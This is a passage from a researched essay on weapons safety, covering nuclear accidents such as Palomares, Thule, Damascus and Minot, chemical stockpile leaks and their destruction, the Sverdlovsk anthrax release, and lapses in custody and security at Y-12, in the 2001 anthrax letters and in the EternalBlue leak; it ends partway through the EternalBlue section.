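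Spain had no limits for radioactivity in soil, so it had to negotiate them with the United States before the clean-up could go ahead. Spain's nuclear board wanted to remove even fairly lightly contaminated soil, while the US Air Force pushed for higher thresholds, according to Diario de Almería's *Palomares cumple 60 años con el plutonio aún bajo tierra* (2026). In the end, workers had to remove only soil reading at least 60,000 counts per minute. That is nearly half a milligram of plutonium per square metre, based on a conversion in slides from a meeting of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Where readings were between 10,000 and 60,000, workers washed the soil or dug it over. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation home in some 4,800 barrels. Ploughing had diluted the rest of the plutonium but left it in the ground.

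By 1969 an American commission had settled 522 claims by residents for a total of $600,000. The land became a larger problem from the 1980s, when farmers and developers wanted to use more of it. In 1996 the European Union set a general limit on the public's radiation exposure of 1 millisievert a year, less than half of what people receive on average from natural sources. New surveys by CIEMAT, the Spanish research centre that monitors the site, found more contamination than expected in some places. CIEMAT fenced off the worst land and in 2010 drew up a plan to clean it up.

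About 50,000 cubic metres of soil on some 40 hectares at Palomares still need treatment, and sorting would reduce this to about 6,000 cubic metres of waste. Spain has no permanent store for the waste and wants the United States to take it. The two governments signed a non-binding statement of intent in 2015, and The Diplomat in Spain's *Government formally asks US to remove contaminated soil from Palomares area* (2023) reported a formal Spanish request, but neither has led to any removal. In RTVE's *Palomares, 60 años del accidente radiactivo y de una limpieza pendiente* (2026), a lawyer for the environmental group Ecologistas en Acción argues that Spain should store the waste itself and puts the cost of the plan at €31 million.

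The group has gone to court twice. In 2021 the judges refused to set a deadline for the clean-up. Hablando en Plata's *Palomares* (2026) reports that they agreed in January 2025 to hear a second case. In April 2026 the government's lawyers answered that the government has no legal power to order the clean-up. According to Europa Press' *La Abogacía del Estado rechaza que el Gobierno deba limpiar Palomares*, they also said that residents receive less than 0.1 millisievert a year and that large earthworks could do more harm than the contamination.

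The group's lawyer told RTVE that the dose is equal to 200 X-rays a year. He cited a high americium reading from one street but no measurements of residents. The official figure has better support. According to the Department of Energy's *Public Health Risk Assessment*, CIEMAT has offered residents yearly medical checks and measured the plutonium in their bodies since 1966. But that figure describes people living beside fenced land, and doesn't show that anyone could safely farm or build on it, which the 2010 plan is meant to allow.

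The New York Times has reported on American airmen who worked on the clean-up and fell ill decades later, though illness alone does not show that plutonium caused it. *EE. UU. valora indemnizar con 150.000 dólares a 350 veteranos* (Actualidad Almanzora, December 2026) reported that the United States was considering paying $150,000 in compensation, apparently to each of 350 veterans sent to Palomares.

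### Thule, 1968

The patrols went on after Palomares. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the navigator's compartment of a B-52 near Thule, an American air base in north-west Greenland. Smoke filled the aircraft, and the crew had to eject before the pilot could reach the runway. Six men survived and the co-pilot died. The abandoned bomber turned around, hit the sea ice about seven miles from the base and burned.

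The fire destroyed all four hydrogen bombs, and their conventional explosive probably detonated as well, scattering plutonium over the ice. Over four months, crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water, along with debris, and shipped it all to the United States. The Pentagon never established how much material had escaped, but reported normal readings in the surrounding area afterwards. Danish workers who helped with the clean-up later sought compensation for illnesses they blamed on it. The accident was also a diplomatic embarrassment, because Denmark, which governs Greenland, did not allow nuclear weapons on or over its territory.

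In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan was more worried about the radar at Thule than about the plutonium. The radar gave early warning of Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic. American commanders expected a Soviet attack to begin by destroying it, so if they suddenly lost contact with the base, they would need to know whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. They therefore kept a B-52 circling nearby so that its crew could look down and report, and the bomber that crashed was on this mission.

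Sagan argued that this precaution could have caused a false alarm. If the bomber had crashed into the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both the base and the aircraft that was supposed to check on it. If one of the bombs had also produced a nuclear explosion, detectors near the base would have reported it. Together, these signals would have looked to officers in the United States like the start of a Soviet attack. This would have been a common-cause failure, because one crash would have produced several pieces of evidence that seemed independent.

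The worst case requires two unlikely events at once, a crash on the base and a nuclear explosion. After a crash alone, commanders would have lost contact with the base without knowing why, but their other radars would have shown no missiles. The argument is still a serious criticism of the planning, because an aircraft without bombs could have watched the base just as well.

### Damascus, 1980

The Titan II was the largest American missile, with a warhead of about nine megatons. Its liquid propellants stayed in the tanks for years so that it could launch at short notice. As the missiles aged, their seals corroded and leaks became more common. The Center for Defense Information cites an Air Force count of 125 accidents at Titan sites between 1975 and 1979. In 1978 a leak of poisonous oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, killed two airmen in Kansas.

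In September 1980 a repairman in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell off the work platform, bounced and pierced a pressurised fuel tank. The Air Force evacuated the silo and the surrounding area and called in specialists from Little Rock. About eight and a half hours after the puncture, fuel vapour in the silo exploded. The blast killed one member of the team, injured 21 other people and blew off the silo's 740-ton door. It also threw the warhead about 600 feet, but crews recovered it intact and there was no radioactive contamination.

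### What the official list counts

The explosion at Damascus led the Pentagon to draw up its list of 32 accidents, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday narrative summaries of accidents involving nuclear weapons* (2013). The Pentagon defines an accident as an unexpected event involving a nuclear weapon or its components that results in a launch that could risk war, a nuclear detonation, the burning or conventional explosion of a weapon, radioactive contamination, theft or loss, or a hazard to the public. None of the listed accidents caused a nuclear detonation, and only those at Palomares and Thule spread nuclear material widely.

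Which events appear on the official list of accidents depends on how officials classify them. They left out a 1966 case in which a warhead came off a missile aboard a Navy ship, fell eight feet and was dented, because they classed it as a "significant incident". The list also omits a 1965 fire in a Titan silo at Searcy, Arkansas, that killed 53 people, probably because the missile had no warhead at the time. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) highlights the omission of four accidents during launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. This omission is harder to explain, because the Pentagon had told the press about at least two of them.

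The official total has also changed, from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 after Damascus. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons had been involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. That figure counts weapons and includes minor mishaps, so it does not mean that the Pentagon hid more than a thousand accidents. The list of 32 is best read as a minimum for serious American accidents up to 1980.

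### After the accidents

Within days of the crash at Thule, McNamara ordered nuclear weapons off the bombers on airborne alert. The Pentagon ended the practice that year, citing the accidents, the rising cost, and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. The missiles probably mattered a good deal. The patrols had continued after the earlier crash at Palomares, but by 1968 the United States could give them up without depending on bombers that might be destroyed on the ground.

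Armed bombers stayed on ground alert until 1991. The Air Force retired its last Titan II in 1987. The remaining land-based missiles use solid fuel, which can still catch fire but cannot leak or give off explosive vapour as the Titan's fuel did.

According to Podvig (2014), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever flown armed bombers on regular patrols. Soviet crews also removed the warheads from 1960s land-based missiles when the missiles reached the end of their service life, while the United States kept armed Titan missiles in use. He knew of no serious accident with a deployed Soviet or Russian land-based missile, apart from a few mobile launchers that rolled over.

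The Soviet record at sea is worse. Most Soviet submarine missiles used liquid fuel, and crews regularly loaded and unloaded missiles and torpedoes with the warheads attached. Leaks, fires and explosions followed, though none detonated a warhead. In December 2011 a Russian submarine caught fire during repairs in dry dock, apparently with all its nuclear missiles on board.

Podvig thinks the Soviet Union probably took weapon safety more seriously than the United States did, but he calls the available information scarce and fragmented. The claim that Soviet bombers did not fly regular armed patrols is fairly secure, because such flights would have been hard to hide for decades. The lack of known silo accidents is much weaker evidence of safety, because the Soviet government could hide a fire at a remote missile base far more easily than the United States could hide four bombs falling on a Spanish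 village.

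## Leaks from chemical and biological stocks

A chemical munition can leak while it lies untouched in a bunker, because the agent inside slowly corrodes the metal around it, whereas most of the American nuclear accidents began with an aircraft. The American stockpile held more than 30,000 tons of agent at its largest, according to the Department of Defense's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* (2023). It consisted mainly of mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs, and the nerve agents sarin and VX, which can kill within minutes. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced an end to production and pledged to use the existing weapons only in retaliation. From then on the ageing weapons served purely as a deterrent.

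### The M55 rocket

The M55 was an artillery rocket with a nerve agent warhead. The US National Research Council's *Disposal Options for the Rocket Motors From Nerve Agent Rockets* (2012) dates its manufacture to 1961–65. *Expert panel reviews long debated chemical rocket handling, disposal options*, an article on the rockets in Kentucky, cites an Army count of more than 400,000. The Army never fired one in combat and had declared them obsolete by 1981.

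Sarin turns acidic with age and can eat small holes in a warhead. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1994) reports that 1,824 munitions leaked to the outside between 1983 and 1993, most of them M55 rockets filled with sarin. In 1992 about one M55 in 400 had such a leak, more than ten times the rate for other munitions. Air monitors pick up these leaks quickly, and crews then seal the munition in an airtight container. Leaks inside a rocket are harder to deal with because the agent may reach the explosive or the fuse and make them more sensitive, and nobody can detect this without taking the rocket apart. In 1985 the Army estimated from a small sample that 1 to 3 percent of M55s had internal leaks.

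The propellant also breaks down slowly as it ages, giving off heat. Manufacturers add a stabiliser that absorbs the harmful products, but as it runs out, the breakdown speeds up. If heat then builds up faster than it can escape, the rocket may ignite by itself. In 1985 Congress ordered the M55s destroyed because of this risk, according to a report summary from the National Academies. The Army could take the propellant out of its other munitions, but the M55's design made that difficult.

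Nobody knew how long the stockpile would remain safe. The Army stated in 1993 that it was safe until 2004, but GAO found that this estimate relied on old propellant samples, with only one or two from some production lots. The Army had never sampled a leaking rocket because it considered this too dangerous, so its data left out the rockets most likely to fail. Sandia's engineers, who reviewed the evidence for GAO, warned that the airtight containers might increase the danger by keeping the agent in contact with the rocket's other parts.

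Later tests partly confirmed the warning. Inspectors sampled 99 sealed sarin rockets at the Tooele depot in Utah, according to an appendix from the National Academies. Pressure had built up in some containers, and the propellant had less stabiliser left than they expected. Even so, in 2002 the Army estimated the yearly chance of self-ignition among sealed leaking rockets at no more than about 6 in 100,000. The chance that lightning would ignite a rocket was at least 6 in 10,000 a year at each site. These figures are uncertain by a factor of about ten, but self-ignition seems to have been a fairly small part of the risk.

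High Country News (1994) reported that the Army, in an earlier report to the National Research Council, had confused days with weeks and predicted that rockets might detonate within 17.7 years. The corrected figure was about 120 years. Leaks were the more immediate problem, especially for the people who maintained the weapons.

### Okinawa, 1969

The United States shipped its first chemical weapons to Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American control, in 1952 for possible use in the Korean War. More followed in 1962 and 1963, according to The Japan Times' *Leak finally led to removal of chemical weapons from Okinawa* (2013). The islanders did not know about the weapons, and Shimabukuro (2011) writes in *Forty years after the removal operation of stocks of U.S. poison gas* that people living beside the Chibana depot never learned what it held.

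On 8 July 1969, nerve agent leaked at the depot on Okinawa and exposed 23 soldiers and an American civilian. Mitchell (2019) interviewed one of the soldiers, Daniel Plemons, for *I was exposed to nerve agent on Okinawa*. Plemons was 19 and helped maintain the weapons. A companion article by Mitchell (2019) cites a report that classed almost 29,000 of the depot's rockets as defective.

When the leak became public, Japan demanded that the United States remove the weapons. The Nixon administration planned to send some to a depot in Oregon that already stored similar munitions. Oregon Encyclopedia's *Operation Red Hat* describes how the administration dropped the plan after the state's governor, Tom McCall, led public opposition. In 1971 the military shipped 13,000 tons of munitions to Johnston Island, a remote American atoll in the Pacific, and people along the road to the port had to leave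 their homes during the operation. Workers on the atoll destroyed the last of the Okinawa weapons in 2000, 31 years after the leak.

### Storage or destruction

To destroy a chemical munition, workers have to take it out of its bunker, drive it to a plant, open it and break down the agent. Each step could release agent that might otherwise have stayed contained. The Army therefore had to compare the danger of destroying the weapons with the danger of keeping them.

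It did this in 1996 for Tooele, which held 42 percent of the stockpile. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Chemical Events at Army Chemical Agent Disposal Facilities* (2002) summarises the results. The analysts estimated how often each kind of accident would happen and how many people it would kill. They left out sabotage, terrorism and war. For continued storage, the risk to the public broke down as follows:

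| Cause of release | Share of the risk to the public |
|---|---|
| Earthquake | 82% |
| Sarin leaking from one-ton containers | 11% |
| Lightning | 4% |
| Aircraft crash | 2% |
| Maintenance, such as isolating leaking munitions | About 1% |

Earthquakes strong enough to threaten the stockpile strike Tooele less than once in 1,000 years, but they account for most of the total risk because a single one could damage many bunkers at once (a common-cause failure). The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment and Management at Deseret Chemical Depot* (1997) describes the main scenarios, in which stacks of munitions tip over or steel-arched bunkers collapse on them.

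Earthquakes, which could strike while munitions were unpacked, also made up 97 percent of the public risk from the disposal plant. Accidents that began in the plant's own operations made up less than 1 percent. The analysts expected 0.00006 public deaths a year during the first stage, in which the plant would burn sarin for about nine months. That stage alone would cut the risk from the remaining stock by two-thirds. After nearly three years, the risks of both storage and disposal would be almost gone.

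The assessment also led the Army to dispose of the most dangerous munitions first. The original schedule included two early rounds of mustard disposal, which would have done little to reduce the storage risk. After the assessment showed that a 50,000-gallon propane tank accounted for about half of the earthquake risk at the plant, managers cut the fuel in the tank to less than 10,000 gallons.

Destroying the stockpile shifted some of the danger from the public to the plant's roughly 500 workers. The Army calculated a 1 in 7 chance that an accident with chemical agent would kill at least one of them over 7.1 years. In deaths per year, that is about 300 times the figure for the public in the first stage. The council's committee saw staff without eye protection and obstructed walkways, and concluded that the plant lacked an established safety culture.

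In 2002 the council judged that the risk of continued storage "overwhelms the potential risk of processing and destruction", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Incineration of Chemical Arms Backed*. The council took no position on whether burning was better than other methods, which was the main dispute with the plants' neighbours.

### Why the neighbours objected

In 1986 the Army proposed burning the chemical weapons at its Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, and residents protested the risks to their health and surroundings, according to Pettey (2022). Craig Williams, who became the campaign's best-known figure, told the Alicia Patterson Foundation that incineration would create a "landfill-in-the-sky". Federal agencies answered that monitors and filters would keep emissions at safe levels.

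In March 1994 the Army suspended operations at its incinerator on Johnston Island after nerve agent escaped. That September the contractor at the Tooele incinerator dismissed its head safety officer, Steven Jones, after he refused to sign a statement that more than 3,000 hazards were acceptable. Jones said the incinerator was badly designed and that his supervisors had told him not to put criticism in writing. These were allegations, and four investigations were under way when High Country News reported them.

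The Army's manner made the dispute worse. The National Academies' *Review Criteria for Successful Treatment of Hydrolysate* (2015) quotes a study that called the Army's dealings with citizens "mechanistic and dismissive". The Chemical Weapons Working Group, a coalition of the plants' opponents, accused the Army of exaggerating the danger of storage to rush local communities and Congress into accepting incinerators. The confusion of days and weeks was good evidence for this accusation. Some neighbours favoured the plants. A county commissioner in Tooele wanted the plant there to destroy weapons from other states as well, because this would keep its staff in work for longer.

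The Army's comparison is a good argument for destroying the weapons soon, but not for choosing burning as the method. It also came from the organisation that wanted to build the incinerators. It covered only accidents, while many neighbours worried about daily emissions from the chimneys, which the Army assessed separately. But meeting the neighbours' demands carried its own risks, since any delay left the weapons in their bunkers for longer. Extra carbon filters, for example, would have cleaned the exhaust further but could have caught fire, or broken down and stopped the plant.

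Opponents of incineration won at Blue Grass and at Pueblo, Colorado. The Army dropped incineration at Blue Grass in 2002, and plants at both sites broke down most of the agent with hot water and chemicals instead.

### The end of the stockpile

The United States began destroying its chemical weapons stockpile on Johnston Island in 1990. Congress had originally set a deadline of September 1994, but the last weapon, an M55 rocket filled with sarin, was destroyed at Blue Grass on 7 July 2023. Nearly 90 percent of the stockpile was gone by 2012. *DOD destroys last chemical weapons in arsenal* (Garamone, 2023) puts the total at nearly 3.5 million munitions and more than 22,500 one-ton containers.

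In 1985, the military first estimated that destroying the U.S. chemical weapons stockpile would cost $1.8 billion, according to Williams in a report by Public News Service (2014). By 1994 the Army expected to spend $8.5 billion. Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) gives a final cost of around $40 billion, an estimate from John Isaacs of the Council for a Livable World, a disarmament group. The work at Blue Grass and Pueblo accounted for $13.5 billion, and officials expected closing the plants to cost another $2.5 billion. The work was expensive partly because the weapons weren't designed to be taken apart and had become fragile with age, as WHYY's *The world is officially 'free' of chemical weapons. Here's what that means* explains.

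The American stockpile was the last to be destroyed of those declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW (2023), which oversees the treaty, has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes worldwide. Undeclared stocks may remain. Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, notes accusations that Russia and Syria have kept some.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American agencies believed spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology centre in the city. The Biological Weapons Convention had banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons since March 1975, so the Soviet government could not admit to a leak from a weapons programme without admitting it had broken the treaty.

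The most detailed explanation of the leak comes from Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the programme's civilian branch. He told PBS Frontline that workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system and noticed soon afterwards. The review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives a similar account, in which the machines ran for several hours without the filter. If this is right, one worker's omission was enough to cause the leak, because nobody checked the filter before the machines started. Alibekov did not belong to the military centre, so his account may be second-hand. Officials at the centre said they had been working on a vaccine and knew of no leak.

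The evidence for the source of the outbreak is much better. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) is based on research that began in the city in 1992. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used a list of the dead that the government had compiled to compensate families, along with gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with survivors and relatives. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

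Five army reservists helped to date the release. They lived and worked in other parts of the city, but attended daytime classes at a base next to Compound 19 from Monday 2 April. The researchers worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day that week. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along this strip only on 2 April, and it seldom did later in the month. Livestock died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line.

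Contaminated meat is unlikely to have produced a strip of cases in line with one day's wind, and the autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The study leaves little doubt about where and when the release happened, but it did not establish what caused it. The death toll is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers conducted no interviews inside Compound 19. Witnesses have put the toll at about 105.

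The official denial lasted 13 years. In 1988 Soviet physicians told audiences in the United States that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, and several of the researchers who later disproved this explanation found it plausible. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". The head of Yeltsin's disarmament committee still expressed doubt.

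### How secrecy made the outbreak worse

The military did not tell the civilian authorities what had happened, according to Dawn. Hospital officials heard only that they should prepare for some kind of infectious disease. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release. By then at least 14 people had died, according to Meselson and colleagues' case table. Vaccination began in mid-April.

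The false explanation also drew effort away from the people at risk. Police shot stray dogs, and officials burned meat at checkpoints on the roads into the city. Medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, though many victims had probably breathed in the spores at work. Eighteen of the known patients worked at one ceramics factory.

An immediate warning could have saved lives, though nobody can say how many. In the fatal cases, illness most often began nine or ten days after exposure, so doctors would have had time to give antibiotics to many people downwind before they fell ill. If Alibekov is right that staff soon noticed the missing filter, someone at the centre could have raised the alarm almost at once.

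The American stock on Okinawa had also been secret, but no treaty banned the United States from owning it. Washington could therefore admit the leak and promise to remove the weapons, though doing so was embarrassing. The Soviet government risked far more by telling the truth, and its programme had not even served as a deterrent, because it was hidden.

### Rules for keeping such stocks

Inspectors need to examine the items in the worst condition as well as those that are safe to handle. GAO recommended that the Army sample M55 rockets at every depot and include leaking ones. The Army planned to sample only at Tooele, the one depot with a suitable building. GAO also found that the Army had no plan for disposing of the rockets in an emergency. Tooele later received a list of bunkers for staff to check first after an earthquake.

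Smaller stocks limit the damage from any one failure, especially if the owner also divides them up. A bunker typically held about 4,000 M55 rockets, and Army tests showed that a fire in one rocket could spread to many of the others.

Distance from towns matters most for agents that travel on the wind. About 5,000 people lived inside Compound 19 and another 10,000 on the base next door, with a dense residential district beyond. Choosing a remote site at the start is better than moving the stock later, because the move is dangerous and, as Oregon showed, the new neighbours may refuse to take it.

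Neighbours and local doctors should know in advance what a site holds and be told immediately if any of it escapes. This openness can conflict with security. After the attacks of September 2001, the Army reconsidered whether to publish its risk assessments for other sites, because the assessments might have helped an attacker. But a government can keep a building's weak points secret and still tell the nearest hospital which agent to prepare for.

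Finally, the owner should destroy a stock once it no longer deters anyone, and should plan for its destruction when designing the weapons. The M55 rocket had no military value by 1981, but people living near the stocks faced the risk for another 42 years.

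## Lost custody, theft and copying

A leak needs only corroded metal or a missing filter. Diversion needs a person to carry off or copy something, though that person may mean no harm and may not even know what he is carrying. It usually happens as a chain. Somebody gets access to a weapon, material or tool and removes or copies it, and the owner does not notice until it is too late to stop the loss. Owners try to break the chain at several points:

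| Protection | Step it interrupts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and barriers | Access by outsiders | Does not stop people who are allowed in |
| Personnel screening | Access by unreliable staff | Misses people who hide their problems or change later |
| Two-person rule | Removal or tampering by one person | Fails if both collude, or if each trusts the other to have checked |
| Inventory and custody checks | The delay before anyone notices | Cannot reveal copying |
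| Permissive action links | Use of a stolen weapon | Leaves the thief with the fissile material |

The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon, and both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Screening covers workers' health, finances and past conduct, and supervisors are supposed to keep watching them for trouble as long as they hold the job.

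### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong tries. The United States developed these locks mainly because it kept bombs at its European allies' bases. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and a lone American sentry guarding them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe.

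Accounts still differ on how readily the American military accepted the locks. Many officers feared that the code might not reach them in a war, another instance of the always/never dilemma, and the Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, said in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros, and that crews' checklists included making sure it stayed that way. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. Blair was describing his own job and the Air Force had the records, but outsiders can't check either account. If Blair was right, commanders accepted the lock and then made it useless, which is a clear case of Feaver's "paradox of control".

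But the locks also helped the military by making it easier to justify leaving bombs at foreign bases. Congress might otherwise have wanted to bring the bombs home.

### Minot, 2007

A lock is little help to an owner who has lost track of the weapon. In 2007 the US Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Crews at Minot were supposed to remove the nuclear warheads before loading the missiles under the wings of a B-52, six to a side. On 30 August a B-52 flew with the warheads still inside six of its twelve missiles.

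The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a Pentagon advisory panel under the retired general Larry Welch, traces the mistake to a change of plan. Staff had decided to send a different pylon, whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used every day, so the crews collected an unprepared pylon from the old list. Missiles with and without warheads look the same from outside and were stored in the same building.

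Several checks should have caught the error. Senator Carl Levin went through most of them with Air Force generals at a hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008):

- The crew that opened the storage building did not check what each missile contained.
- A deputy maintenance chief noticed that the pylon was the wrong one, but did not tell his supervisor or ask for a check.
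- The driver who towed the missiles to the aircraft did not check them.
- The scheduling office let the pylon leave without verifying its status.
- The crew chief at the aircraft accepted the load without checking it, according to Welch's panel.
- The bomber's navigator inspected only the pylon under the right wing, which was the harmless one. Baker (2007), in *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, quotes a general as saying that nobody ever inspected the other.
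- The aircraft commander did not confirm that his crew had checked every missile.

Nobody missed the six warheads for more than 36 hours. Each was about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the loaded bomber stood at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require, and the missiles sat on the tarmac for another nine hours after it landed at Barksdale. A crew there then followed the correct procedure and found the warheads.

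The Air Force told the Senate that the weapons had been secure and "always in the hands of America's airmen". Levin asked whether the pilots had known they were carrying nuclear weapons, and a general conceded that they had not. People who believe a missile is a dummy do not guard it, or report it missing, as they would a nuclear weapon. The crew might also have jettisoned the missiles in an emergency without knowing they were nuclear.

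About 25 people had failed to carry out a duty. The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear work. Its own investigation blamed poor leadership and discipline among a small group at the two bases, along with declining attention to nuclear work. Welch's panel found that the problems had built up over more than a decade and went beyond the Air Force.

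The details support the conclusion of Welch's panel. Crews were supposed to spend about 45 minutes checking the contents of the storage building before doing anything else. To save time, they had started hitching up the trailer before the check was finished. At Minot, a single sheet of paper had replaced the cones and placards that once marked pylons without warheads. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to compare serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, though it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles. Some of the other crews the panel interviewed did not think that "verify" meant they had to look.

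Four groups were supposed to check the payload independently. They probably all believed the missiles were empty, so every check failed for the same reason, a common-cause failure.

The panel wanted signed handovers restored and nuclear weapons stored apart from dummies. It also found that inspectors had missed the decline because they tested too little, sometimes only the preparation of a single aircraft. *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Welch told the Senate the scope of inspections was "too thin". Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that the board found progress about three and a half years after the flight but recommended fewer inspections. That recommendation is compatible with the panel's criticism, since a few thorough inspections can reveal more than many narrow ones.

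### Y-12, 2012

Unlike the incident at Minot, the security breach at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee was deliberate. Y-12 processes and stores highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the wall of the uranium store, which they defaced and beat with a hammer.

Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The Energy Department Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the alarms went off as the protesters came through the fences. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another searched with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and failed to notice the intruders even though they appeared in the picture. Officers who heard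 the protesters hammering assumed the noise came from maintenance workers.

*Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the government oversight campaign group POGO, says the first guard arrived after 20 minutes. He told investigators he saw the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon and let them fetch things from their backpacks.

A fixed camera covering the place where the intruders broke in had been broken for about six months. Managers at Y-12 did not class cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. When a device failed, managers relied on guards to go and look, but false alarms were common and the guards had probably become complacent. Officials received a daily list of broken equipment but never worked out what the faults meant together, though each might have been tolerable by itself.

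Responsibility was also split between two contractors, one running the cameras and alarms and the other employing the guards. Federal officials believed they could not order repairs as long as the contractor had some substitute in place. Their favourable reports on Y-12 relied on the contractors' own assessments. A separate review two months before the break-in had found a high probability that the site would detect intruders, but it examined only the alarm system. During the break-in, the alarms detected the protesters but the guards failed to respond properly.

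The protesters never got inside the building, so the break-in does not show that thieves could have reached the uranium. But armed attackers would have had the same head start. Afterwards Y-12 repaired its cameras, added barriers and put the guards under the contractor that ran the rest of the site.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the follow-up inspection's test of the guards' knowledge had circulated in advance, with the answers. Inspectors had found a copy in a patrol vehicle the day before the test. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that investigators found no proof of an attempt to cheat, though they doubted the contractors who denied it.

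### The anthrax letters, 2001

In the autumn of 2001, somebody in the United States posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. The surviving letters were postmarked 18 September and 9 October, and doctors recognised the first case in early October. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. Some 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and a mail centre in Washington stayed closed for more than two years. If investigators identified the right man, stronger perimeter security would not have stopped the attack, because he had authorised access to the spores.

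The FBI spent seven years looking for the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. It first focused on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's research institute for infectious diseases in Maryland, but later cleared him. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), genetic tests traced the spores to a flask at the institute labelled RMR-1029. Investigators ruled out the other people with access to it and concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who kept the flask, had acted alone. Ivins died after an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

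The FBI asked the National Research Council to review the science. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) agrees that the spores belonged to a strain called Ames, which the Army institute had held since 1981 and had shared with other laboratories. It found the genetic results consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask, but thought the Department of Justice had overstated how conclusive they were, for several reasons:

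- The link depended on a few mutations that appeared both in the letters and in the flask. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not explored this possibility rigorously.
- The FBI compared the letters with samples that laboratories had sent in, but its instructions were too vague to ensure that they all prepared the samples in the same way.
- The spores in the letters did not come straight from the flask. Somebody would have had to grow and purify a new batch.
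- Preparing the spores might have taken anything from two or three days to several months, and the council could say little about the skill required.

The council did not review the rest of the criminal case, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory before each mailing, so it took no view on his guilt. The Army institute remains a likely source despite the council's objections, but the scientific evidence alone does not rule out others.

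If the Department of Justice is right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, personnel screening failed. Ivins had authorized access to the flask of anthrax spores, and the department quotes emails from before the attacks in which he described worsening mental health problems. Counting flasks would not have exposed him, because someone can take a drop of a living culture and grow more elsewhere without visibly changing the original.

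### EternalBlue, 2017

Software can be copied without anyone losing a physical weapon. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computers, and EternalBlue was one of its best tools. It exploited a flaw in how Microsoft Windows shares files over a network and let an attacker run any program on a vulnerable machine. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story from May 2017, reports that the agency used the tool for more than five years. One former employee compared it to "fishing with dynamite" and said the whole Defense Department would have been exposed if a target had discovered the tool and turned it on the United States.

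In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools online. The NSA then warned Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue, one of the agency's tools, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue in April. How it got the tools is unclear, but former officials said they were identical to ones that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken. Prosecutors charged Martin with stealing government property and alleged that he had taken secret data for years.

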